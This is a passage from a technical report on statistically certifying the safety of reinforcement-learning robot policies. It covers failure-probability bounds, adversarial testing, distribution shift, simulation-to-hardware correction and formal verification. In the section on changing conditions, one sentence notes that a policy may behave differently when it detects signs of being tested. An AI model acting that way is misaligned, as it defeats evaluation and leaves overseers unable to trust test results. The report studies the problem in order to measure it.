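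A poor choice of stages can cause the same error as sampling wind from only one side. Suppose the stages measure the robot's distance to the obstacle in front of it, but half of all collisions come from behind and happen without the robot first getting close to anything in front. The runs kept at each stage will lead to frontal collisions, and the estimate will probably be about half of the true p. Repeating the procedure with differently defined stages is a useful check, although both estimates can leave out the same kind of collision.

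### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, an algorithm looks for starting states and disturbances that make the policy fail. When only one run in a million produces a violation, random testing gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. A policy fails more often early in its training, so in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on those early failures to predict which situations would be dangerous for the finished policy.

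"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" (Uesato et al., 2018) compared random testing with a search guided toward likely failures, using simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot. Random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computation as training had used. The guided search found failures in minutes to hours instead of days.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling, so that the search could help estimate p. If f(x) is the chance of failure from starting state x, the variance is lowest when the tester samples each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times √f(x). Starts that fail only occasionally then get a larger share of the runs than they would if the tester weighted by f(x) itself. The main risk is that the finished policy fails in ways that its weaker predecessors didn't, because the predictor would then direct the search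 away from those failures.

Five years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied a related idea to driverless cars. They trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and to drive normally otherwise, which kept most of the weights close to 1. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

A different type of search analyses the network directly. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe solvers that search a given range of inputs for one that makes the network choose a forbidden action. In one example, a robot with slightly noisy distance sensors has an obstacle straight ahead, and the solver looks for readings that would make the robot drive forward. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.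 The solver also examines only a single decision, so the input it finds may never occur in an actual episode, or the robot may recover a step later. The tester should therefore test the input in the simulator before counting it as a violation.

A reproduced failure disproves the claim that the policy never breaks the rule, but it doesn't show how likely a violation is. In the wind example, a search might find a failure at a gust of 8.2. If the policy fails above 4, p is one in 32,000, but if it fails only above 8, p is less than one in a quadrillion. The number of failures found doesn't show p either, because an optimiser that has found one dangerous gust can find a thousand others close to it. To estimate p, a tester has to sample from a known distribution and apply the right weights.

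A search that finds no failures puts a bound on the failure probability p only if we assume something about how likely the search is to find them. If we knew that a search would find a failure at least half the time whenever p is above ε, five independent searches without a failure would let us claim with about 97% confidence that p is at most ε, since 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%. In practice nobody knows that success rate. A developer can estimate it by planting known faults or by searching weaker policies, but the result applies to those faults and policies, and the faults that remain in a well-tested policy may be harder to find. When a developer reports a search that found no failures, the most useful details are what the search could vary, how long it ran, and which known failures it could find.

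### The safety paradox

Rare violations also make training harder. Many algorithms learn a function that predicts how close each state is to a violation, and use it to steer the policy away from unsafe states. Yang, Teh and colleagues argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (2026) that as the policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so the function becomes less accurate and the policy may become less safe again.

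Their function is F(x) = E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps from state x to the first violation and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.97, a violation in ten steps gives 0.74, one in 100 steps gives 0.05, and a state from which no violation can occur gives 0. Suppose the learner estimates F by averaging K runs from the same state, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of T. The first theorem states that the expected relative error is at most

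|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ.

Under the second theorem's conditions, a safer policy has a larger σ. Its μ is also larger because violations take longer to occur, and both increases raise the bound.

In a random walk, for example, an agent starts ten steps from a cliff and moves towards it with probability q at each step. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the average time to reach the cliff rises from 12.5 steps to 50, and its standard deviation σ rises from 2.7 to 35. With γ = 0.97 and K = 100, the bound on the relative error rises from about 2% to more than 500%. The actual expected error rises much less, from about 0.6% to 5%.

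Experiments support the paradox better than the theorems do, and the theorems cover less than the paper's title implies. Both theorems assume that the average time to a violation is finite, which excludes any state from which the policy has a chance of staying safe forever. The second also requires that the policy moves closer to a violation at least half the time, so it doesn't apply to policies that reliably stay away from violations. Its proof makes the policy safer one state at a time and assumes that each change leaves σ the same in every other state. That assumption is false if the agent can reach the changed state from another state.

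Yang and colleagues address the rarity of violations by training a second policy, the dual policy, to cause violations while staying similar to the main one. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the dual policy collects half of the training data. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies. These weights multiply over the steps of an episode and can shrink to almost nothing, so the algorithm limits how far the policies can diverge. This all happens in a simulator, where the extra violations do no harm. A violation by the dual policy doesn't show that the main policy would commit one, because the main policy might never take the same actions.

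The experiments compared the method with and without the dual policy on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five training runs per task and the same total amount of data. Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task. Adding it raised that share about tenfold on most tasks and reduced the prediction errors in the four tasks where they were measured. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode in the last tenth of training, with the standard deviation across runs.

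| Task | Without the dual policy | With the dual policy |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| PointPush | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Humanoid velocity | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The improvement on PointGoal is clear, and reward was nearly the same (25.8 versus 26.5). On PointPush, the runs vary too much to tell whether there was an improvement. Using the dual policy more often helped up to a point, but activating it whenever more than half of recent states looked safe increased violations on average, possibly because the data then differed too much from the data the main policy generates.

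These unsafe-step counts are very low for the benchmark but still far from one in a million. By Boole's inequality, an average of 0.09 unsafe steps per episode means that at most 9% of episodes contain a violation. If each violation lasts nine steps, 1% of episodes contain one. Each training run had 2 million steps, or about 2,000 full-length episodes. Even if a frozen policy had completed all of them without a violation, the 95% upper bound on p would be 0.15%.

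## From the tested environment to the one where the policy is used

Every bound so far assumes that future episodes come from the test distribution, the one from which the tester drew starts and disturbances. If 459 clean episodes show that p is at most 1%, that result holds only for the simulator or laboratory where they were run. Real use nearly always differs, because floors are more slippery, sensors get dirty and people do things that nobody simulated. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. Running more test episodes doesn't solve it, because they only make the estimate of p more precise for the test distribution.

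### Two rules for carrying a bound over

Let p_test be the violation probability in the test and p_use the one in real use. The simplest way to connect them uses the total variation distance η, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The episode contains a violation" is an event, so

p_use ≤ p_test + η.

If p_test is 1% and η is 5%, p_use is at most 6%, and it can come close to that limit. Suppose 5% of episodes in use involve a situation that the test never included, such as a glass door, and the policy always fails there. Then p_use is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%.

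The rule applies to other statistical guarantees too. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of ρ in total variation lowers its guaranteed probability by ρ. A tester can account for a known shift by testing against a stricter limit. To show that p_use is at most 1% when η is 0.5%, they must show that p_test is at most 0.5%, which takes 598 clean episodes at 95% confidence instead of 299. If η is 1% or more, no number of test episodes is enough.

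The other rule uses ratios. If no kind of episode is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, then

p_use ≤ M · p_test.

M is the largest importance weight needed to correct the test results for real use. Cloete and colleagues' bound for modified policies is the same rule, with M = αᴴ. For rare violations, the rule is much better than adding η, because its bound shrinks in proportion to p_test. But M is infinite if anything can happen in use that could never happen in the test.

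The earlier wind example shows how much the rules can differ. In the test, gust strength follows a standard normal distribution, and the policy fails when gust strength exceeds 4. The last column assumes that no gust is stronger than 6 in either direction. Without that cap, M would be infinite in both changed settings.

| Gusts in use | True p_use | Bound from η | Bound from M |
|---|---|---|---|
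| Same as in the test | 0.0032% | 0.0032% | 0.0032% |
| Mean higher by 0.1 | 0.0048% | 4.0% | 0.0057% |
| Standard deviation 20% larger | 0.043% | 8.8% | 0.65% |

The bound from η is too loose to show that p_use meets a limit of one in a thousand, even though the true p_use meets it in every row. The bound is loose because it must cover the case where the whole shift consists of new violations.

### Why the size of the shift is hard to measure

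Both rules require a number that the tester usually doesn't have. Showing with 95% confidence that unfamiliar situations make up at most 5% of use takes at least 59 real episodes, all without an unfamiliar situation. But 59 real episodes without a violation would show directly, at the same confidence, that p_use is at most 5%, a tighter bound than the 6% from the first rule. M is even harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of episode whose probability changes most, and that kind may be too rare to have appeared in either set of data.

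*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists three ways to set the size of a shift: using prior knowledge, collecting additional validation data, and trying several values to see how the result changes. Trying several values makes the uncertainty explicit, but it gives a range of bounds without showing which one applies.

An engineer who understands the physics can sometimes calculate an upper bound on η from differences at each step. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) trained a policy for a simulated drone on a simplified model in which the drone tilts immediately as commanded. In the full model, a separate controller tilts the drone, which takes time. They prove that η for a whole episode is at most the sum of the largest total variation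 distances between the two models at each step. A controller that follows the commands more closely reduces these distances and so gives a stronger guarantee.

Because the differences add up over an episode, the models must differ by less than 0.005% per step on average to keep η below 5% over 1,000 steps. If neither model contains randomness, the total variation distance between them is 100% even when the positions they predict are only a millimetre apart. The equations that Rabiei and colleagues give for their drone contain no noise, so their theorem can't provide a useful number for it. Their experiment still supports the general idea. They ran 100 starts for each controller setting, and the policy left the safe area only with slow, poorly damped settings. For each setting with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3.0%, slightly above the 2.5% they allowed in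 training.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a separate gap for each state and action, so it doesn't apply the worst mismatch everywhere. But it bounds only the difference in the average next state. A rare gust or a slipping wheel barely changes that average but could still cause most of the violations.

Changing the test is often easier than measuring the shift. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) trains its safety filters first, then tests the finished policy on starting states drawn from the distribution in which it will operate. An engineer could similarly record where a warehouse robot's jobs begin and use those positions in the simulator. This corrects the starting positions, but the simulated friction, sensors and people may still be wrong.

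### What an average over starts conceals

A policy can keep the same overall p and be far more dangerous for some users than for others. Like the certified humanoid, a policy with p = 1% may fail every time from one start in a hundred. An ordinary test draws a new start for each episode and counts only violations, so it can't distinguish this policy from one that fails 1% of the time from every start.

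If a group of starts makes up a share q of the test, the violation probability within that group can be as high as p/q. If p is 1%, that probability can reach 10% in a group that makes up 10% of the test, and 100% in a group that makes up 1%. A customer whose building always produces starts from that 1% group could then have a violation in every episode, even though the certificate is correct. This is the ratio rule with M = 1/q = 100.

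*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested five trained policies with success rates of about 95%. None had a collision in 100 random trials, yet a formal analysis found inputs for each that could lead to a collision with a wall. The results are compatible, since 100 trials without a collision don't rule out a violation probability of up to 3.0%. The analysis doesn't show how often such inputs occur.

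A tester who cares about particular groups can test each one separately. Suppose there are 20 types of building, equally common in the test. In an overall test of 299 episodes, each type gets about 15, so even if none of them has a violation, the upper bound on that type's violation rate is 18%. To show that every type's rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 episodes without a violation for each, or 5,980 in total. If the 95% confidence has to cover all 20 claims together, the tester needs 597 for each, or 11,940. The tester should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because a search through enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

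No finite number of random episodes can show that a policy meets the safety constraint from every start when starting positions vary continuously. The tester would also need an assumption, for example that violation probabilities change only gradually between nearby starts. Neural network policies can break that assumption, because a small change in the input can switch the chosen action.

### A certificate from simulation and a few runs on hardware

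*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) reports one of the few attempts to use statistically tested policies outside the simulator. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a four-rotor drone to a given position. The method, Curr-ES, uses the same loop of search and testing as SMC-ES, which Curcio also co-wrote, and adds a way to enlarge the region of starting states that the certificate covers.

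The algorithm begins with a small region in which a conventional controller is provably stable, according to a simplified linear model. When a policy passes the test there, the algorithm stretches the region along one axis, continues training and tests again. If no policy passes, it goes back to the last successful region and tries another axis. The final region was 6.14 times the original size for the cart and 224 times for the drone. The cart's state has four dimensions and the drone's has 12, so if both figures are volumes, both regions grew by about 57% per axis on average.

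As with SMC-ES, the certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation or too low a reward. The test draws starting states uniformly from the region. In the robust version of the method, the disturbances are random errors of 5% in the observations and 1% in the actions. These errors are the only allowance for all other differences between the simulator and the hardware, including friction, delays and air currents.

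On the real cart, they ran three controllers from displacements of 10, 20 and 28 centimetres, with and without a powerful fan blowing. The robust policy settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds in all six conditions, while the version trained without noise took 14 to 20 seconds. Both had passed the same kind of test in simulation, so the certificate did not indicate this difference. The real drone flew through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage, again with and without the fan. Both learned policies completed the course, but the conventional controller failed when the fan was on. Its mathematical guarantee depended on the linear model, which illustrates the observation in *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) that formal checks are only as good as their physical assumptions.

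These runs show that the policies can work on hardware, but they provide little evidence about p_use. The paper lists one result per condition and doesn't state how often each run was repeated. It reports settling times and tracking errors but not the number of violations. Even if the six cart conditions had been drawn at random from real use, six runs without a violation would give a 95% upper bound of 39% on p_use.

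The policies from the first stage of training are more informative, because they show that a change of simulator was enough to make a certified policy fail. They had also passed the test at 1%, on the smaller region. When transferred, the cart policy trained without noise failed to balance the pole. Neither of the first-stage drone policies completed its course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real machine.

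Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large certified region is essential for transfer and that its size indicates how ready a policy is. Their results suggest a connection between the region's size and transfer, but the later policies also had more training, which could explain the improvement. "Essential" is too strong, because the first-stage cart policy trained with noise did complete its task.

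### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a laboratory uses both 60 real trials and thousands of simulated ones, pooling them would be a mistake, because the simulated results would outweigh the real ones and the simulator's errors would bias the estimate. Wan and colleagues point out the most worrying error, in which a policy succeeds in simulation where the real robot would have failed.

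Prediction-powered inference uses the real trials to measure and remove this bias. The tester runs each real trial in the simulator as well, with the same object in the same place, and runs many more cases only in the simulator. The estimate is

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a policy violates the constraint in 8% of 1,000 simulated episodes. The tester repeats 60 of these episodes on the robot and sees nine violations, compared with six in the simulator for the same 60. Adding the difference of 3/60, or 5 percentage points, to the simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 13%. This estimate is unbiased even when the simulator is poor, if the tester chose the 60 episodes at random.

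Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects and copied the table, cameras and lighting into a simulator. Their method, SureSim, computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. They scored partial success between 0 and 1 and used 60 pairs in each test.

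| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first row, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the 60 real scores was an average over five positions, so the test still took 300 runs of the robot.

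The last two rows use the same robot, policy and simulator. The only difference is that Badithela and colleagues left out the fourth position in one of them. That position was harder both in reality and in the simulator. The simulator apparently predicted which position was difficult but not which objects the robot would drop, so without that position its results added no useful information.

Simulation helps only if the difference between paired real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. Adding more simulations also stops helping beyond a certain point, because the uncertainty from the 60 pairs remains. In one experiment, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations, but SureSim's interval stopped shrinking after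 about 5,000.

**Using simulators to place bets.** Pairing is often impractical, since someone has to reproduce each real scene in the simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing by using simulators in the betting tests described earlier. Before each real trial, the algorithm uses several simulators to decide how much to bet against each possible value of the true average. After the trial, it gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well. Only the real results change the gambler's money, so the stated confidence holds even if the simulators are bad, although bad simulators lead to poor bets and a wider interval.

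The method was tested on artificial data and on results from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. Its intervals were about 10% narrower than those from other methods with up to ten real trials, and 32% narrower with up to 30. With a deliberately biased collection of simulators, the intervals were still 23% narrower on average, but the results varied so much that some intervals were wider.

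These savings apply to averages such as success rates and tracking errors, but they largely disappear for a strict safety limit. The guarantee has to hold even if the simulator is completely wrong. Unless testers assume something about how far the simulator can be from reality, they still need 299 real episodes without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation per episode is at most 1%.

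### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust methods make that assumption explicit. The user specifies a maximum shift, and the guarantee holds for every distribution within that shift of the tested one. These methods often build on conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around the output of any predictor.

Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, and an engineer wants the prediction error to stay within a margin in 90% of episodes. The engineer records the largest error in each of 99 calibration episodes and sorts these errors by size. If a new episode comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it is at most the 90th smallest recorded error with probability at least 90%. If the planner always finds a path that keeps the robot at least that far from every predicted position, the robot will avoid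 collisions in at least 90% of episodes.

If the distribution can shift by r in total variation, the guarantee falls to 90% − r. The engineer can compensate by choosing a higher-ranked error as the threshold. The table shows how much this raises the threshold when errors follow a normal distribution.

| Assumed shift r | Level needed before the shift | Margin compared with no shift | Fewest calibration episodes |
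|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.00 | 9 |
| 5% | 95% | 1.19 | 19 |
| 9% | 99% | 1.57 | 99 |
| 9.9% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 999 |
| 10% or more | Impossible | No finite margin | None is enough |

A larger margin makes the robot more cautious, and doubling it may leave no path through a crowded corridor. With a 1% limit on violations, the method can tolerate only shifts below 1%, so it tolerates the least shift where safety calls for the strictest limits.

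Other ways to measure a shift can give smaller margins. A bound on the Wasserstein distance limits how far outcomes move. For example, if every prediction error can grow by at most 20 centimetres, adding 20 centimetres to the margin is enough. A bound on the Lévy-Prokhorov distance also allows a small share of outcomes to change completely, which suits a sensor that is usually a little less accurate and occasionally fails. The engineer then has to justify both how far most outcomes can move and what share can change completely.

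In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the assumed shift small by measuring part of it. Their robot observes something that affects how others behave, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial calibration data for the observed value. The robust margin then has to cover only the remaining difference between the model and reality, though the user still has to choose r for that difference. In simulated traffic, this method had fewer violations than an earlier one that used a fixed set of calibration data. They found that the robust margin was necessary even when the artificial data were close to the real data.

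Violations can exceed the set limit when the shift goes beyond the calibrated range. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests this with a robot that chooses among several candidate actions and refuses to act if none seems safe enough. The limit on violations was 5%. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and between 3.8% and 4.4% after three mild changes. With noise beyond the calibrated range it rose to 8.7%, and with still more noise to 11.2%. The medians make the results look better than they are, since the guarantee held in only 86% of cases even under the original conditions, and in 34% with the excess noise. The paper recommends calibrating for slightly more noise than the user expects.

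A policy can also stop when conditions look unfamiliar, which removes the need to limit the shift in advance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proves guarantees for this approach under arbitrary changes in how the environment behaves. The guarantees put no general limit on how often the policy stops, because a completely unfamiliar environment may require it to stop every time. If the shift is small in total variation, the stopping rate can rise only by a correspondingly small amount. Stopping works well for a robot arm that can wait for help, but a drone in mid-air or a car on a motorway needs a safe way to stop.

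### When conditions change after the test

Conditions may change after a policy is tested. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the new violation probability by the old one plus a constant L times the size of the change. If each millimetre of tyre wear adds at most 0.2 percentage points, a robot with a violation probability of 1% when tested would have one of at most 2% after 5 millimetres of wear. An engineer could use this bound to decide when to replace the tyres or test again, but would have to find L first. The bound also holds only if risk increases gradually, so it would fail if a sensor suddenly stopped working at −10 °C.

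Adaptive conformal methods handle gradual change by widening the margin after errors and narrowing it after successes. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the guarantee these methods provide covers only the average over time. If it rains on 10% of days and a robot breaks the rule in 10% of episodes on those days and never on dry ones, its long-run rate is 1%, but someone who encounters it in the rain still faces the 10% rate.

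People also change their behaviour in response to the policy. Suppose other drivers cut in front of a driverless car in 2% of test episodes, and the car breaks its safety rule in 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its p_test is about 0.3%. If drivers learn that the car always brakes and start cutting in during 20% of episodes, p_use rises to about 2.1%, although neither the policy nor the road has changed. Testers can't observe this in advance, because the drivers in the test haven't had time to learn. The policy can also behave differently in the test and in use if it responds to signs of being tested. This is one reason the weakening of oversight described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) matters for evaluation.

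Updating the policy also invalidates a margin calibrated with the old policy, so *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance based on an estimate of how much the update can change the outcome from the same starting point. The allowance is only as reliable as that estimate, so collecting new calibration data is safer for a large update.

Operators can limit the harm from all these changes by introducing a policy gradually and recording violations under real conditions. For example, 299 supervised episodes without a violation in one building would support a 1% limit there, if the episodes were representative and the supervisor never had to intervene. If the supervisor did intervene, the operator should count that episode as a violation unless they can show that the policy would have stayed safe on its own. To apply the same limit to a building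 with different floors, lighting or users, the operator would need new episodes there or a good reason to believe that the differences don't matter.

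## When a proof can take the place of sampling

An engineer who has a complete model of the environment can calculate p instead of estimating it from episodes. The calculation covers every state in the model, including events too rare to appear in any test of practical size. But the result is only as accurate as the model, so the engineer has to know much more about the system than a tester who just counts violations.

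### Calculating p exactly

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe model checking as exploring every possible execution of a finite model. The software either confirms that all executions meet a requirement or returns one that doesn't. Probabilistic model checking also computes how likely the bad executions are. For a learned policy, it works like this:

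1. Fix the policy. The decision process lists transition probabilities for every action in every state, and the engineer keeps only those for the action the policy takes. What remains is a Markov chain, a model with random transitions but no choices.
2. Mark the unsafe states and the states where an episode ends safely.
3. Write one equation for each remaining state. The chance of reaching an unsafe state from there is the average of that chance over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
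4. Solve the equations and average the results over the distribution of starting states.

Suppose a robot has a 0.001 chance of disaster at every step and a 0.099 chance of finishing its job, and otherwise carries on as before. If x is the chance that disaster strikes before the job is finished, then

x = 0.001 + 0.9x,

which gives x = 0.001/0.1 = 1%. This number needs no confidence level, because nobody sampled anything.

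Belzner and Wirsing's grid problem is small enough to handle the same way. Robot and obstacle each occupy one of 25 cells, so there are 625 states, and the engineer has to run the network only once in each. With a horizon of 50 steps, the software works backwards from the last step, updating all 625 states each time. Each state has at most five possible next states, so the calculation takes at most about 156,000 multiplications. A rule that tolerates four collisions needs a collision counter in the state, which makes the model about five times larger. A laptop could therefore calculate in under a second what PSyCo estimated from up to 1,000 episodes.

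If the policy has memory, each state of the chain must combine the environment's state with the contents of that memory. In *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints*, Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018) limit the memory in advance because finding a policy for their kind of requirement is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

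The engineer may know only that the chance of disaster is between 0.0005 and 0.002 per step. If the chance of finishing is still 0.099, p lies between 0.0005/0.0995 ≈ 0.5% and 0.002/0.101 ≈ 2%. A model that gives a range for each transition probability is called an interval model, and the software solves it by assuming the worst value in every range. An uncertainty of 0.001 per step adds up to about one percentage point in p because an episode lasts ten steps on average.

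These ranges are often estimated from data, so the proof's conclusion is still subject to statistical error. Ten disasters in 10,000 observed steps give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018 per step, which puts p between about 0.5% and 1.8%. But 10,000 steps are about 1,000 episodes, and ten violations in 1,000 episodes give nearly the same interval for p directly. The model adds only the assumption that every step has the same risk.

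A learned model is more useful when a violation needs several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose 1% of episodes reach a skid and 1% of skids end in a crash, so p is 0.01%. A tester with a simulator runs 1,000 episodes from the start and sees ten skids, then runs another 1,000 from the beginning of a skid and sees ten crashes. The upper bound on each probability is 1.83% at 97.5% confidence, and multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound on p of 0.034% at 95% confidence. If the tester had instead run 2,000 ordinary episodes and seen no crash, the bound would be 0.15%. The calculation assumes that the simulated skids are like those in ordinary episodes, so the bound is wrong if the real ones start at higher speed.

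The number of unknown probabilities matters too. The grid problem has up to 3,125 transitions, and if each needs its own range, the tester has to divide δ among all of them. An engineer who knows that the obstacle moves the same way everywhere needs to estimate only its five move probabilities.

### Why finite tests can't cover an unlimited horizon

Suppose a policy has a hidden fault that causes a violation with probability one in ten million at each step. A test of 459 episodes of 1,000 steps each will trigger the fault only about 4.5% of the time (1 − 0.9999999⁴⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.045). Usually, then, the test will show no violations, which gives 99% confidence that p, the probability of a violation in an episode, is at most 1%. That bound is correct for 1,000-step episodes, where the true p is 0.01%. But a robot that keeps running is certain to have a violation eventually, after 11.6 days on average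 at ten steps per second.

However long a test is, it can miss a fault that will eventually occur. A test with N steps in total has about a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs with probability 1/(20N) per step. To draw any conclusion about an unlimited horizon, the tester has to know something about the system that rules out such faults.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a similar limit for learning. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a language for requirements on whole runs, such as "always stay upright" or "eventually reach the goal". The paper shows that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment, from a reasonable number of samples, only if the requirement is finitary. A requirement is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run meets it. "Always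 stay upright" isn't finitary unless it has a time limit, such as 100 steps.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. The agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with a small probability r and the second leads to a trap with the same probability. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. An agent that knows which environment it's in can reach the goal with certainty, but until it has seen a transition out of the waiting state, it can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

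ln(2δ) / ln(1 − r)

samples. For δ = 5%, this is 2,302 samples when r is 0.001 and 23 million when r is one in ten million. Since r can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help, because the theorem covers that case as well. In their experiments, existing algorithms did need more samples as r fell.

The theorem is about finding a nearly optimal policy, while a tester only needs to judge a fixed one, but both tasks are hard for the same reason. The theorem implies that the samples can't guarantee that the learned policies are good, though they may still be good.

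An engineer can get around the limit in several ways. They can set a finite horizon, as most tests in this report do. They can accept an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, even if the answer is sometimes useless. They can discount the future, although this changes the requirement. Or they can add knowledge about the environment, such as how long it takes to settle into a steady state or the smallest nonzero transition probability.

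In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) show how knowing a minimum transition probability helps in testing. Suppose a run keeps moving between two safe states, and every transition in the system is known to have a probability of at least 1%. If either state had a transition out of the pair, the probability of the run missing it 500 times in a row would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%. After about 500 visits to each state, the tester can stop the run and conclude with 99% confidence that it would never leave the pair. An earlier method needed a number of runs that grew exponentially with the number of states.

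*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends this kind of guarantee to systems that include choices. It reports reasonably precise results within minutes on problems where earlier guarantees would have taken longer than the age of the universe to compute.

However, the result depends mostly on the assumed minimum transition probability. A tester who assumes a minimum of 1% has ruled out the one-in-ten-million fault without testing for it. Allowing for transitions that rare would take about 46 million visits to each state. The minimum is easy to find when the probabilities are written down, as in the code of a randomised network protocol, but nobody can look it up for a physical robot. In the grid problem, it is 20% if the obstacle picks its five moves equally often, and 21 visits are then enough.

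### Bounding a network's outputs over a region

A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so an engineer can't run the policy network in each one. They can instead calculate bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of readings at once.

Suppose a policy sees an obstacle x centimetres ahead and computes two intermediate values, a = max(0, x − 20) and b = max(0, 115 − x). Its score for driving forward is 2a, its score for turning is a + b, and it takes the action with the higher score. The sensor reads 50 but may be off by 10, so the engineer wants to prove that the robot turns for every x from 40 to 60. Interval bound propagation calculates the range of each value from the ranges of the values before it:

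| Distance x | Range of a | Range of b | Highest forward score | Lowest turning score | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 to 40 | 55 to 75 | 80 | 75 | No |
| 40 to 50 | 20 to 30 | 65 to 75 | 60 | 85 | Yes |
| 50 to 60 | 30 to 40 | 55 to 65 | 80 | 85 | Yes |

The first attempt fails even though the robot always turns. The turning score is 95 throughout the region, because a rises exactly as b falls, but the method treats the two ranges as unrelated and combines the lowest a with the lowest b. Splitting the region in half makes the ranges narrow enough for a proof. Real verifiers do the same with thousands of intermediate values and use tighter bounds, but they can still take exponential time in the worst case.

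Like the searches for forbidden actions, this proof covers only a single decision. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can build up over an episode even if the policy is robust at every step. To cover whole episodes, an engineer needs a model of the robot's movement and has to pass a set of possible states through the policy and the model repeatedly. The bounds are a little too wide at each step, and the excess accumulates until the set includes unsafe states that the robot could never reach.

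This kind of analysis also covers the worst case without accounting for its probability. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, arbitrarily strong ones are possible, and no policy is safe in all of them. The engineer can instead prove safety for all gusts up to 4.5 standard deviations, so that p is at most the probability of a stronger one. Over 1,000 steps, that probability is at most 0.7%, and therefore so is p.

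### Certificates for whole episodes

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a deterministic version, in which the function is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and can never go from zero or negative to positive in a single step. If such a function exists, the system stays safe forever. The engineer can prove this by checking only single steps, without following the set of possible states over time.

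When there is chance in the system, the value may sometimes rise, so the condition applies to its average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a function V that meets four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/ε in every unsafe state.
4. Until the robot reaches its goal or V reaches 1/ε, the average value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

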